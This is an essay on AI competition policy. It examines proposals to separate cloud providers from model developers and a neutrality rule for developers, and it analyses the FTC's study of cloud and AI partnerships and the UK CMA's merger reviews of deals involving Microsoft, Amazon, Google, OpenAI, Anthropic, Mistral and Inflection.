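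The ban might cover more than its supporters expect. It applies to any business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model, with no exception for models that belong to someone else. Read literally, it would stop Amazon's cloud from reselling Claude, and Anthropic depends heavily on such sales. Customers could still buy directly from Anthropic, but many would have to change how they buy.

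The draft also does not cover companies that use their data centres only for themselves. Ramzanali accepts that this permits some vertical integration, such as Meta's. Google could therefore comply by no longer renting out computing power, keep its data centres and chips for Gemini, and remain the most integrated company in the industry. Anthropic and other developers that rent from Google would then have one fewer supplier. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the companies to sell their cloud businesses as going concerns.

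Shareholders might not lose from a sale. Ramzanali points out that they would exchange one asset for another, and that investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. An independent cloud company might also win customers who dislike buying from a competitor.

### When refusing a rival pays

The case for separation depends on whether cloud companies have a reason to harm the developers they supply. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) told the FTC that cloud companies have such a reason when chips are scarce. A cloud company can then reserve its computing power for its own models or for developers in which it has invested. But refusing a customer also loses revenue, so doing this could raise or lower the company's profits.

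In a hypothetical example, Northcloud earns a profit of $200 million a year by renting computing power to Rival, a model developer, and also sells its own model. Rival has 1,000 business customers and makes a profit of $300 million a year. Each customer that switched from Rival to Northcloud's model would bring Northcloud $500,000 a year. If Northcloud refuses to serve Rival and loses the whole $200 million, it needs 400 of them to switch to break even.

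| Situation | Northcloud's loss | Customers who move to Northcloud | Northcloud's gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival quickly finds another cloud | $200m | 60 | $30m | −$170m |
| Rival has nowhere else to go and closes | $200m | 500 | $250m | +$50m |
| The same, but Northcloud owns 20% of Rival | $260m | 500 | $250m | −$10m |
| Chips are scarce, and Rival finds another cloud only after a delay | $50m | 150 | $75m | +$25m |

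In the third case Northcloud also loses its 20% share of Rival's $300 million profit. A stake in a developer therefore gives a cloud company less reason to refuse that developer, but more reason to refuse its competitors. In the last case Northcloud loses only $50 million, because somebody else rents most of the chips that Rival leaves. During a shortage, the cloud company loses less money by refusing a developer, just when the developer has the most trouble finding another supplier.

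Anthropic looks fairly safe by this analysis. It uses several clouds and has long contracts with them, and several of its suppliers own shares in it. A young developer with one supplier and no long contract is more exposed. A cloud company could also harm a developer without refusing to supply it, by charging it more or giving it lower priority, while still keeping part of the profit from renting to it.

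In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, accepts that foreclosure can harm competition by forcing a newcomer to enter two markets at once. Barnett regards this as a sound reading of the Microsoft case, in which Netscape had no operating system of its own, but adds that the excluded rival must be at least as efficient as the company excluding it. Otherwise, the law harms customers by protecting a worse competitor. This condition is hard to apply to AI because a developer that is behind one year may be ahead the next.

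### When integration lowers the price

Courts once worried that a monopolist could use its power at one level of a supply chain to earn a second monopoly profit at the next. Barnett describes how economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago attacked this idea from the 1950s to the 1970s. They argued that a monopolist can already collect all the available profit by setting the right price at its own level. If it expands into the next level, it probably does so to save money, for example by removing a second mark-up, which can leave both the company and its customers better off.

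This example is also invented. At a price of *P* dollars a month, (100 − *P*) thousand people will subscribe to an AI assistant. The cloud company spends $20 a month to provide each subscriber's computing power, and the developer has no costs besides computing power.

Suppose first that the two companies are separate. The cloud company charges the developer *w* dollars per subscriber, and the developer chooses *P* to maximise its profit:

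(*P* − *w*) × (100 − *P*)

The best price for the developer is halfway between *w* and 100, so the number of subscribers is (100 − *w*)/2 thousand. The cloud company knows this and chooses *w* to maximise its own profit:

(*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*)/2

The cloud company earns the most by charging $60. The developer then charges $80, and 20,000 people subscribe. The cloud company earns $800,000 a month and the developer earns $400,000.

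If one company owns both businesses, it treats computing power as costing $20 and maximises (*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*). It charges $60, a quarter less than customers pay when the companies are separate, and 40,000 people subscribe, twice as many as before. Its profit is $1.6 million, compared with a combined $1.2 million for the two separate companies.

Separation would therefore raise prices if nothing else changed. But the second mark-up exists only because the cloud company in the example has no competition. If competition between several clouds pushed the price of computing power down to $20, an independent developer would also charge $60. The efficiency argument for integration is therefore strongest where clouds face little competition, which is also where foreclosure is most likely.

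A contract could also prevent double mark-ups if the cloud company sold computing power at cost and charged the developer a fixed monthly fee. The developer's average price would fall as it bought more, which amounts to a volume discount. Ramzanali's draft bans volume discounts in its separate rules on cloud pricing, because large customers can use them to get better terms than small ones. The draft could therefore create double mark-ups and outlaw one of the simplest ways to prevent them. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that a regulator could instead set the price, as regulators have long done for utilities.

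### Neutrality for model developers

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would leave ownership unchanged and apply one level higher, to developers that sell access to their models. They adapted its wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed telephone companies. Their sample law covers price, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions of a model. A developer could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably.

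The sample law would also bar a developer from requiring customers to buy unrelated products along with its model, charging them for switching to another model, or using private information from a customer's application to build a competing product. The developer would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer to Congress, which could pick the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator, and could let states and private parties sue as well. They prefer a statute to other routes because an FTC rule would end up in court, antitrust suits would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little incentive to bind themselves.

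The sample law needs more work in a few places. Its definition of a foundation model would cover almost any AI system, including a spam filter sold as a service. It does not define "similarly situated" customers, although the main rule depends on that phrase. The security exception provides that nothing in the law shall require a developer to protect against malicious or illegal activity, when it presumably should provide that nothing shall prevent a developer from doing so. This error matters for safety because developers sometimes have to cut off dangerous users quickly.

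The main evidence for the proposal is Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire the start-up's key people and license its technology, a deal known as a reverse acqui-hire, and Cognition, another coding company, bought what was left.

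Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off, but it might not have. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main rival is not in the same situation as its other customers. The ban on favouring affiliated customers when supply is short would not have guaranteed the company's access either, since Anthropic could have given the capacity to other independent companies.

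In January 2026 Anthropic also restricted the use of its models by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's staff had used the models through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan call the restriction an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) put the case to a wider audience in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted strict neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015. Ramzanali and Wheeler add that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had signalled it would probably buy Cursor. Cursor let its users choose among many companies' models, but under SpaceX it would have a reason to favour xAI's Grok. They also point to OpenAI's purchases of companies in coding, personal finance and health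 technology. Each purchase turns some of OpenAI's customers into its competitors.

These cases show that developers do cut customers off, but they are less clear evidence of the harm that neutrality is supposed to prevent. Anthropic imposed both restrictions, each on a rival model developer or a company thought to be joining one. Neither is a clear case of a developer cutting off an independent start-up because its application was too successful. A developer may also have good reason to be wary of a rival laboratory, which could use the model's answers to train its own model, but the sample law makes no exception for this.

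Narechania and Sitaraman consider neutrality second best to separation because it is harder to enforce. A regulator would rely partly on complaints, and a start-up may be afraid to complain about a supplier it needs. Neutrality would, however, let Amazon and Google keep investing in Anthropic.

### The defence of the partnerships

Barnett argues that separation would target arrangements that have helped competition. On this view, Microsoft and OpenAI divided the work sensibly, because OpenAI was good at research and Microsoft had money and data centres. Venture capitalists might not have risked billions of dollars on a company with heavy losses and no proven business model, and OpenAI could not sell shares to the public. With a commitment of about $13 billion from Microsoft, OpenAI overtook Google, whose researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017.

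Barnett also finds little sign that Microsoft locked OpenAI in. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in January 2025, and in October it gave up the right of first refusal that had replaced the exclusive right. OpenAI went on to buy computing power from Google and CoreWeave. It also licensed its chatbot to Apple and undercut Microsoft on price when selling to businesses. Microsoft took part in about 132 investments in AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, including some in OpenAI competitors such as Mistral. Barnett argues that if regulators had blocked such partnerships, only the largest technology companies could have afforded to build frontier models, and they would have built them in-house.

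This is a serious objection to any rule that bans minority stakes. Anthropic's history supports it, since money from Amazon and Google helped create a competitor to both. But the evidence on exclusivity is weaker than Barnett suggests. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for more than five years, and it relaxed that exclusivity only after OpenAI had become powerful and regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU had begun to examine the deal. Nobody can say how much competition and scrutiny each contributed to the change. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that such deals allow the stronger company to extract favourable terms while the developer is still small.

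The financing argument is also weaker now for the leading developers. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so it has other ways to raise money, though a newcomer today may be in the same position as OpenAI in 2019. Barnett's evidence concerns partnerships between separate companies, so it is much less relevant to whether Google should own both a cloud and Gemini, or Amazon both a cloud and Nova. A rule could separate those businesses and still permit small, passive investments in independent developers.

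Barnett's other main point is that leadership in digital markets changes quickly. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do harm. Each new leader can squeeze the companies that depend on it while its lead lasts, and a start-up may not survive that long.

A more moderate objection is that a government should try rules aimed at particular abuses before it breaks up companies. EU antitrust law already favors this approach. The European Commission may impose a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Von Thun and Hanley reply that companies evade conduct remedies and that these remedies become outdated as technology changes. They cite Microsoft, which the Commission fined €561 million in 2013 for breaking its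 promise to offer European users a choice of browsers. The case shows that a company may break even a simple promise, though the regulator did catch the violation.

### Bills in Congress and rules in Europe

Members of Congress have introduced separation bills, though not specifically for AI. Ramzanali modelled much of the Vanderbilt draft on the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021. That bill would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest, with the FTC deciding platform by platform. A 2023 bill would have given similar powers to a new agency, and another that year would have split up the online advertising business. None became law. When Ramzanali and Wheeler called for neutrality legislation in May 2026, they referred to their own proposals and not to any pending bill.

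Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans several ways in which the platforms it covers could favour their own products, but according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. Britain's equivalent, passed in 2024, has no fixed list of services. Von Thun and Hanley point out that the Competition and Markets Authority could use it to write conduct rules for a cloud company or a model developer without new legislation.

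## The US Federal Trade Commission's study of cloud and AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. Until then, the debate over whether the cloud companies controlled the leading AI developers had relied mostly on press releases and leaks. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), does not propose a remedy, but it documents the conflicts of interest that advocates of separation want to remove.

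### The power to demand answers

The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the study and gave the companies 45 days to respond.

The FTC ordered the companies to produce their agreements, evidence of each company's influence over its partner's products, prices and hiring, and senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition. The companies also had to produce documents about their willingness to supply cloud services or AI to other firms, which bore directly on foreclosure.

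The agency needed a study partly because merger control had not produced this information. Companies must notify US authorities of many large acquisitions in advance, but according to Fortune (2024), Microsoft did not report its investment in OpenAI because the investment did not amount to control. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter accused the technology companies of structuring their deals to avoid notification. An earlier 6(b) study had found that five large technology companies made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report.

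The FTC can use a 6(b) study to learn what companies agreed to and what their executives wrote about it. To establish that a deal was illegal and order a remedy, the agency would have to bring a case, with evidence from rivals and customers as well as from the partners. Slaughter warned at the time that studying a market was not a substitute for enforcement.

### What the partners agreed

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
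|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff collected these figures from press reports and company announcements. The investments total $24.3 billion. In return, the cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, and a share of the developers' revenue. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some of the companies' internal documents described a full takeover of the developer as a possibility, while others expressed less interest in one.

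The cloud companies also gained some influence over the developers, but the amount varied. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff did not find that any cloud company ran its partner's daily business.

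Some of the commercial terms were stricter. OpenAI promised to use only Microsoft's cloud, and at least one developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud. The developer also could not attract customers by offering a substantially better model on its own service. The staff call this kind of term parity. It resembles the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose, except that it protects one powerful partner instead of all customers.

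In return, the developers got discounts on computing power. Some were much larger than certain discounts that the cloud companies advertised, although the staff did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. At least one of the five companies believed that only a few firms could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way for a developer to get enough computing power to be one of those firms.

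### One dollar's round trip

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for an investment that an AI developer spends largely on the investor's cloud. In 2023, for example, Amazon reportedly agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

Suppose that it costs Amazon 60 cents to supply computing power that it sells for a dollar. The 60 cents is an invented figure. One dollar of the investment then travels as follows:

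1. Amazon pays Anthropic $1 and receives a stake worth $1.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar back to Amazon for computing power.
3. Amazon spends 60 cents on chips, electricity and staff, and keeps 40 cents.

Amazon now has a stake worth $1 that cost it 60 cents. Its cloud business has also gained $1 of sales, paid for with Amazon's own money. Anthropic has given up $1 worth of shares and received $1 worth of computing power, which it can use to train a model. If Anthropic sells that model through Amazon's cloud, Amazon takes part of the proceeds.

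The arrangement also limits what the investor can lose. If Anthropic failed after spending the dollar, Amazon would lose 60 cents, minus whatever it could still earn from the servers. One of the cloud companies reasoned similarly about its own partner, writing that in a default it would at least recover its spending on equipment, which it could rent to others or use itself.

At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract. But documents from several of the companies suggested that the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the cloud commitment first among the reasons for its partnership. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested in Anthropic.

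Circular spending is not necessarily harmful. Anthropic needed computing power anyway, and the investment let it pay with shares when it had little revenue. The commitment does harm if another cloud later offers the same service for 20% less and Anthropic has already promised the money to Amazon. A smaller cloud company that cannot afford to invest billions in its customers may lose the business even if its service is cheaper.

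### Scarce chips

FTC staff listed three possible harms as areas to watch. One was that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and hire skilled staff.

Chips were in short supply, and in late 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent them. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips and that this encouraged hoarding. A cloud company also wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts.

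This shows that large customers got chips when small ones did not, but not that a cloud company turned anyone away to protect its partner. A cloud company with no stake in any developer might also prefer a large customer with a long contract. The staff also said they did not know whether supply to start-ups had since improved. To prove foreclosure, an agency would need evidence that a cloud company refused a developer it could profitably have served.

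The evidence on staff is weaker still. It consists mainly of three reverse acqui-hires in 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Inflection's chief executive took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and a founder of Character.AI became one of the three leaders of Google's work on Gemini. These deals moved scarce experts into the largest companies, but they were separate from the three partnerships. A rule against owning shares in AI developers would not have stopped them unless it also covered hiring and licensing.

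### The cost of switching

The staff also worried that a developer would find it hard to leave its partner, both because of exclusivity and spending commitments in their contracts and because developers fit their software to particular chips. Amazon and Google rent out the chips they design but do not sell them, so a developer that relies on Amazon's chips has to switch to different chips if it leaves Amazon's cloud.

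FTC staff cited OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud as an example of how long such a move can take. The companies announced it in July 2019, and 17 months later an OpenAI engineer was still changing some public code, with the note "move to azure". This is thin evidence, because the code belonged to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already superseded, and a company may leave an old project until last. The contracts are better evidence, since OpenAI had promised to use only one cloud.

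### Shared secrets

The staff had more direct evidence for their concern about sensitive information than for their other concerns. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used its partner's own service and tracked its revenue weekly. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" on what AI developers would need from data centres.

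Cloud companies also received technical knowledge that could help them compete. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive, and an internal document at one of the five companies mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other, and one company described this as the main way to transfer technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people and computing power to continue the work.

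A cloud company also learns from developers outside its partnerships. Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models through its cloud in 2024, and a company that runs such a marketplace can see which kinds of model sell before it decides what to build.

These documents establish that information reached companies with competing products, but not how much it helped those companies or whether sharing it harmed customers. A developer may have agreed to share its methods because it valued the money and computing power more than secrecy. Other developers and cloud companies, which had no say in the agreement, may be the ones harmed.

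An authority could address this problem with a conduct remedy, such as barring a cloud company's model builders from seeing its partner's data. The order would need an exception for security. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a spokesperson said the companies would keep meeting, partly to collaborate on safety and security.

### Holyoak's objection and the redactions

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish the report, but the findings were the staff's own. Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak, joined by fellow Republican Andrew Ferguson, dissented only from the part on possible harms (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). President Trump made Ferguson chairman three days later.

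Holyoak agreed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI markets. Holyoak thought the study gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than anyone had published, but that it offered only snapshots of a few deals and drew partly on press reports. Holyoak suggested that future work might examine whether agreements between such companies restrict speech, for example through conditions on what a consumer product may show. Holyoak referred readers to Ferguson's statement for further objections and did not dispute specific evidence about chips, switching or information.

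The staff were also cautious about the possible harms. They wrote that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, and that judging the effects on competition would require facts from other companies in the market. They therefore disagreed with Holyoak mainly over whether to publish a list of possible harms before anyone had tested them.

Redactions make the findings harder to use. The law required the staff to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out names and figures and often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term. The reader cannot tell whether a particular term bound OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether all three partnerships had it. The study could help a legislator decide which practices deserve a rule, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether Microsoft should sell its stake in OpenAI or Amazon its stake in Anthropic, because the most damaging evidence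 is mostly not linked to a named company. The companies' documents also date from no later than September 2024, and the partners have since rewritten much of what the staff described.

### The partnerships since 2025

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing ended within days of the study's publication, and its right of first refusal ended in October 2025. That month OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose as well as profit, and Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for ordinary equity. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

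Within days, OpenAI reached a $38 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, an opinion article in the Financial Times, treats the deal as another sign of consolidation because it ties the most prominent AI start-up to a dominant cloud company. The deal also gave OpenAI another alternative to Microsoft, besides Google and CoreWeave.

Anthropic had never depended on one investor to the same degree. In November 2025 it added a third large cloud provider, Microsoft, which invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell it $30 billion of computing power. When the FTC staff wrote their report, Anthropic's publicly reported commitments to Amazon and Google came to about $7 billion. Its contracts with them are now worth more than 30 times that.

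Lock-in is most serious when one cloud company controls a developer's only source of computing power. OpenAI was once in this position, but Anthropic was not. Both developers became valuable enough for rival clouds to compete for them, which weakens the case for forcing Microsoft, Amazon or Google to sell its stake because the developer cannot switch to another cloud.

But the developers' spending commitments are now far larger than the ones that worried the FTC staff. Even without an exclusivity clause, OpenAI cannot spend money it has promised to Microsoft on a cheaper cloud. Most of these deals also move business among the same three companies. OpenAI has less reason to fear Microsoft than it did in 2024, but what the hyperscalers do as a group now matters more to it.

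OpenAI and Anthropic were also the developers least likely to stay locked in, because they were the most successful. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost their leaders to the cloud companies before they could make suppliers compete for their business. The later contracts also don't resolve the concern about cloud companies' access to developers' sensitive information, since all three cloud companies still compete with the developers they supply.

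### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC's investigation of Microsoft is separate from the study and could lead to a lawsuit. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) revealed it in November 2024, while Lina Khan still led the agency. Officials had by then spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners. The investigation continued under Ferguson, and Fortune (2025) noted that most of the agency's questions to Microsoft concerned software licensing, particularly for cloud computing.

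Competitors complain that Microsoft's 2019 licensing changes make Windows and Office more expensive or harder to use on other companies' clouds. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the FTC is also examining whether Microsoft unfairly bundles AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office, an issue similar to the 1998 case over its browser.

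About a third of the FTC's original questions dealt with AI. They reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a possible competitor. The staff study reports that executives at one cloud company, whose identity is redacted, agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. Microsoft has since built its own models, so any withdrawal from the competition was temporary.

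In early 2026 the FTC sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. In June it was still gathering evidence (Network World, 2026) and had not announced whether it would sue. Bloomberg notes that such investigations do not always end in a case.

If the FTC sued over licensing and won, the obvious remedy would be an order requiring Microsoft to license Windows and Office on the same terms for every cloud. This conduct remedy would leave Microsoft's stake in OpenAI intact. An order against bundling security software would be harder to design. Microsoft has faced a series of damaging hacks and growing pressure to put stronger protection into its main products, so a judge would have to allow for security features that work better when they are built in.

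### The split in Washington

US officials disagree about whether AI has a concentration problem. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" and advised antitrust agencies to be wary of intervening. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he argued that at least five laboratories were working at the frontier and that they overtook one another on some benchmark every week.

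While Gail Slater led the Justice Department's antitrust division, a post she held until February 2026, she presented open markets in AI as part of the administration's strategy for American dominance in technology. She said officials would act against practices that stifled competition, according to PYMNTS (2025). She also argued that being able to build on open models gives start-ups a much lower barrier to entry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

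Techdirt's commentary *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026) reports that the administration fired Slater after repeated clashes with other officials, and takes the firing as proof that the administration had never been serious about antitrust. Bologa reports that Slater has since argued that the AI stack could raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" in one ecosystem. By September she was planning a comeback, according to Hoffman and Goswami's *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* (2026).

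Baasch and Slater are partly talking about different levels of the stack. Five laboratories overtaking one another is good evidence of competition between models, but much weaker evidence of competition in cloud computing, where three companies have most of the revenue and some of the five laboratories are their customers. Slater's warning that cloud companies could favour their own AI applies there, but the FTC's study did not find one doing so.

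The agencies have not followed either view consistently. Under President Biden, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Under Trump, the department dropped that request and cleared Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz. Yet the FTC is reportedly investigating Microsoft and Arm, which designs the basic plans for many processors. Ferguson, who had objected to the staff's list of possible harms, now supervises both investigations. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes his doubts about AI developers that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

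## The UK's merger reviews of AI partnerships

Between May 2024 and March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled on five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. The FTC only studied such partnerships, whereas the CMA had to decide whether each one was legally a merger. It decided that only Microsoft's hiring of almost all the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, was a merger. It then cleared that deal, so none of the five reviews led to a remedy.

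### When a partnership is a merger

Companies do not have to tell the CMA about a merger, so a unit at the authority looks for deals that merit a review. Three conditions must be met before the CMA can consider whether a deal harms competition. First, two businesses must have come under common ownership or control. Second, the deal must pass a size test. In 2024, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal had to have increased their share. Third, the CMA must act within four months of a completed deal becoming public, with some extensions.

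UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and commercial aims. De facto control, the next level, is the ability to determine that policy. The highest level is a controlling interest. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger.

An investor can gain material influence over a company through votes or board seats. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract for computing power can also confer material influence, if an AI developer becomes so dependent on its supplier that the supplier can sway its commercial decisions. A contract to sell the developer's models through a cloud platform can do the same, and is more likely to if it is exclusive or restricts how the developer sells its technology. *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025), an overview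 by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that research agreements can confer material influence if they limit a company's independence.

The five decisions turned on different parts of the test:

| Deal | Decision | New control or influence? | Size test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Not decided | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Passed on share of supply | Merger, cleared |
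| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Failed | Not a merger |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Failed on turnover, share not decided | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No, influence dated from 2019 | Not decided | Not a merger |

### Mistral and Anthropic

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had promised to use Microsoft's cloud, but only for a modest part of its computing power, and it also sold its models through Amazon and others.

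Google had no votes or board seat at Anthropic, but it had a right to consult Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that this right could contribute to influence, but gave it little weight because other investors had similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The companies' internal documents showed plenty of contact between them, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

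These rights were in a private letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

Amazon had similar consultation rights and was also Anthropic's main cloud supplier, so the case for material influence was stronger. But in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because the deal failed the size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the companies' combined share was below 25% on every measure the CMA tried.

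A similar deal would probably meet the size test today. Anthropic's sales have grown greatly, and since January 2025 there has been a third, "hybrid" test, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* lists alongside the other two. It covers purchases by a company with at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, even if the target does not compete with the buyer.

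### Inflection

In a reverse acqui-hire in March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

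The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) addresses whether a team of employees can be an "enterprise", which the law defines as all or part of a business's activities. Merger control does not cover "bare assets", such as equipment or recruits that a company could find separately on the open market. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about the ferry company SeaFrance, the CMA must ask whether the buyer gained something beyond the bare assets because they had already been used together in a business.

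Microsoft argued that it had gained only bare assets. It said that each employee had resigned individually and accepted a separate offer, that the deal did not depend on how many accepted, and that some went elsewhere. The CMA replied that Microsoft had made its offers only after securing the waiver of legal claims, and that the core of the team had moved, whatever the form of the deal.

Microsoft also said the licence merely protected its new staff from lawsuits, and that Inflection still owned Pi and could do what it liked with its technology. But AI technology goes out of date quickly, so the CMA thought Inflection's technology would lose its value without the people who were developing it. Microsoft had even agreed to lend some of them back to help Inflection's new staff.

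The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired a team with its own projects and ways of working, ready to continue developing consumer AI. The team and its know-how were enough to make the deal a merger, and the licence strengthened this conclusion. A company therefore cannot avoid a British merger review simply by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares. The decision does not say how many people a company can hire before recruitment becomes a merger.

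Inflection earned too little in the UK to pass the turnover test, so the CMA needed a 25% share of something. It chose visits to chatbot websites in February 2024:

| Chatbot | Share of UK visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three | 60–70% |

The deal qualified for review only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the ground that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Copilot and Pi together had a share of at most 10%. Microsoft objected that the figures omitted visits through mobile apps and that the people it had hired did not own a chatbot. The CMA considered the figures good enough for a test that decides only whether it may review a deal.

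The CMA then examined whether Microsoft had removed a significant competitor, either in consumer chatbots or in foundation models for businesses. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, performed about as well as many rivals on general tests, and Inflection promoted its emotional intelligence. But Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits, and its share was flat while several rivals grew quickly. Competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as a threat and could copy most of what Inflection was developing. No potential business customer that had looked at Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation.

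This was probably the right decision for Inflection, which was struggling to win users. But the CMA considered only the loss of one competitor, not the combined effect of this deal and the similar ones that Amazon and Google made that year. A start-up is most likely to agree to such a deal when it is already falling behind, so reviews that consider one start-up at a time will tend to end in clearance.

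### OpenAI

The CMA had twice before declined to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it did not investigate the first investment in 2019 because the AI sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing on a new agreement to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again declined because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreement had not changed that.

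The Competition and Markets Authority opened its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had acquired over OpenAI in 2019. It could only examine whether that influence had since become de facto control.

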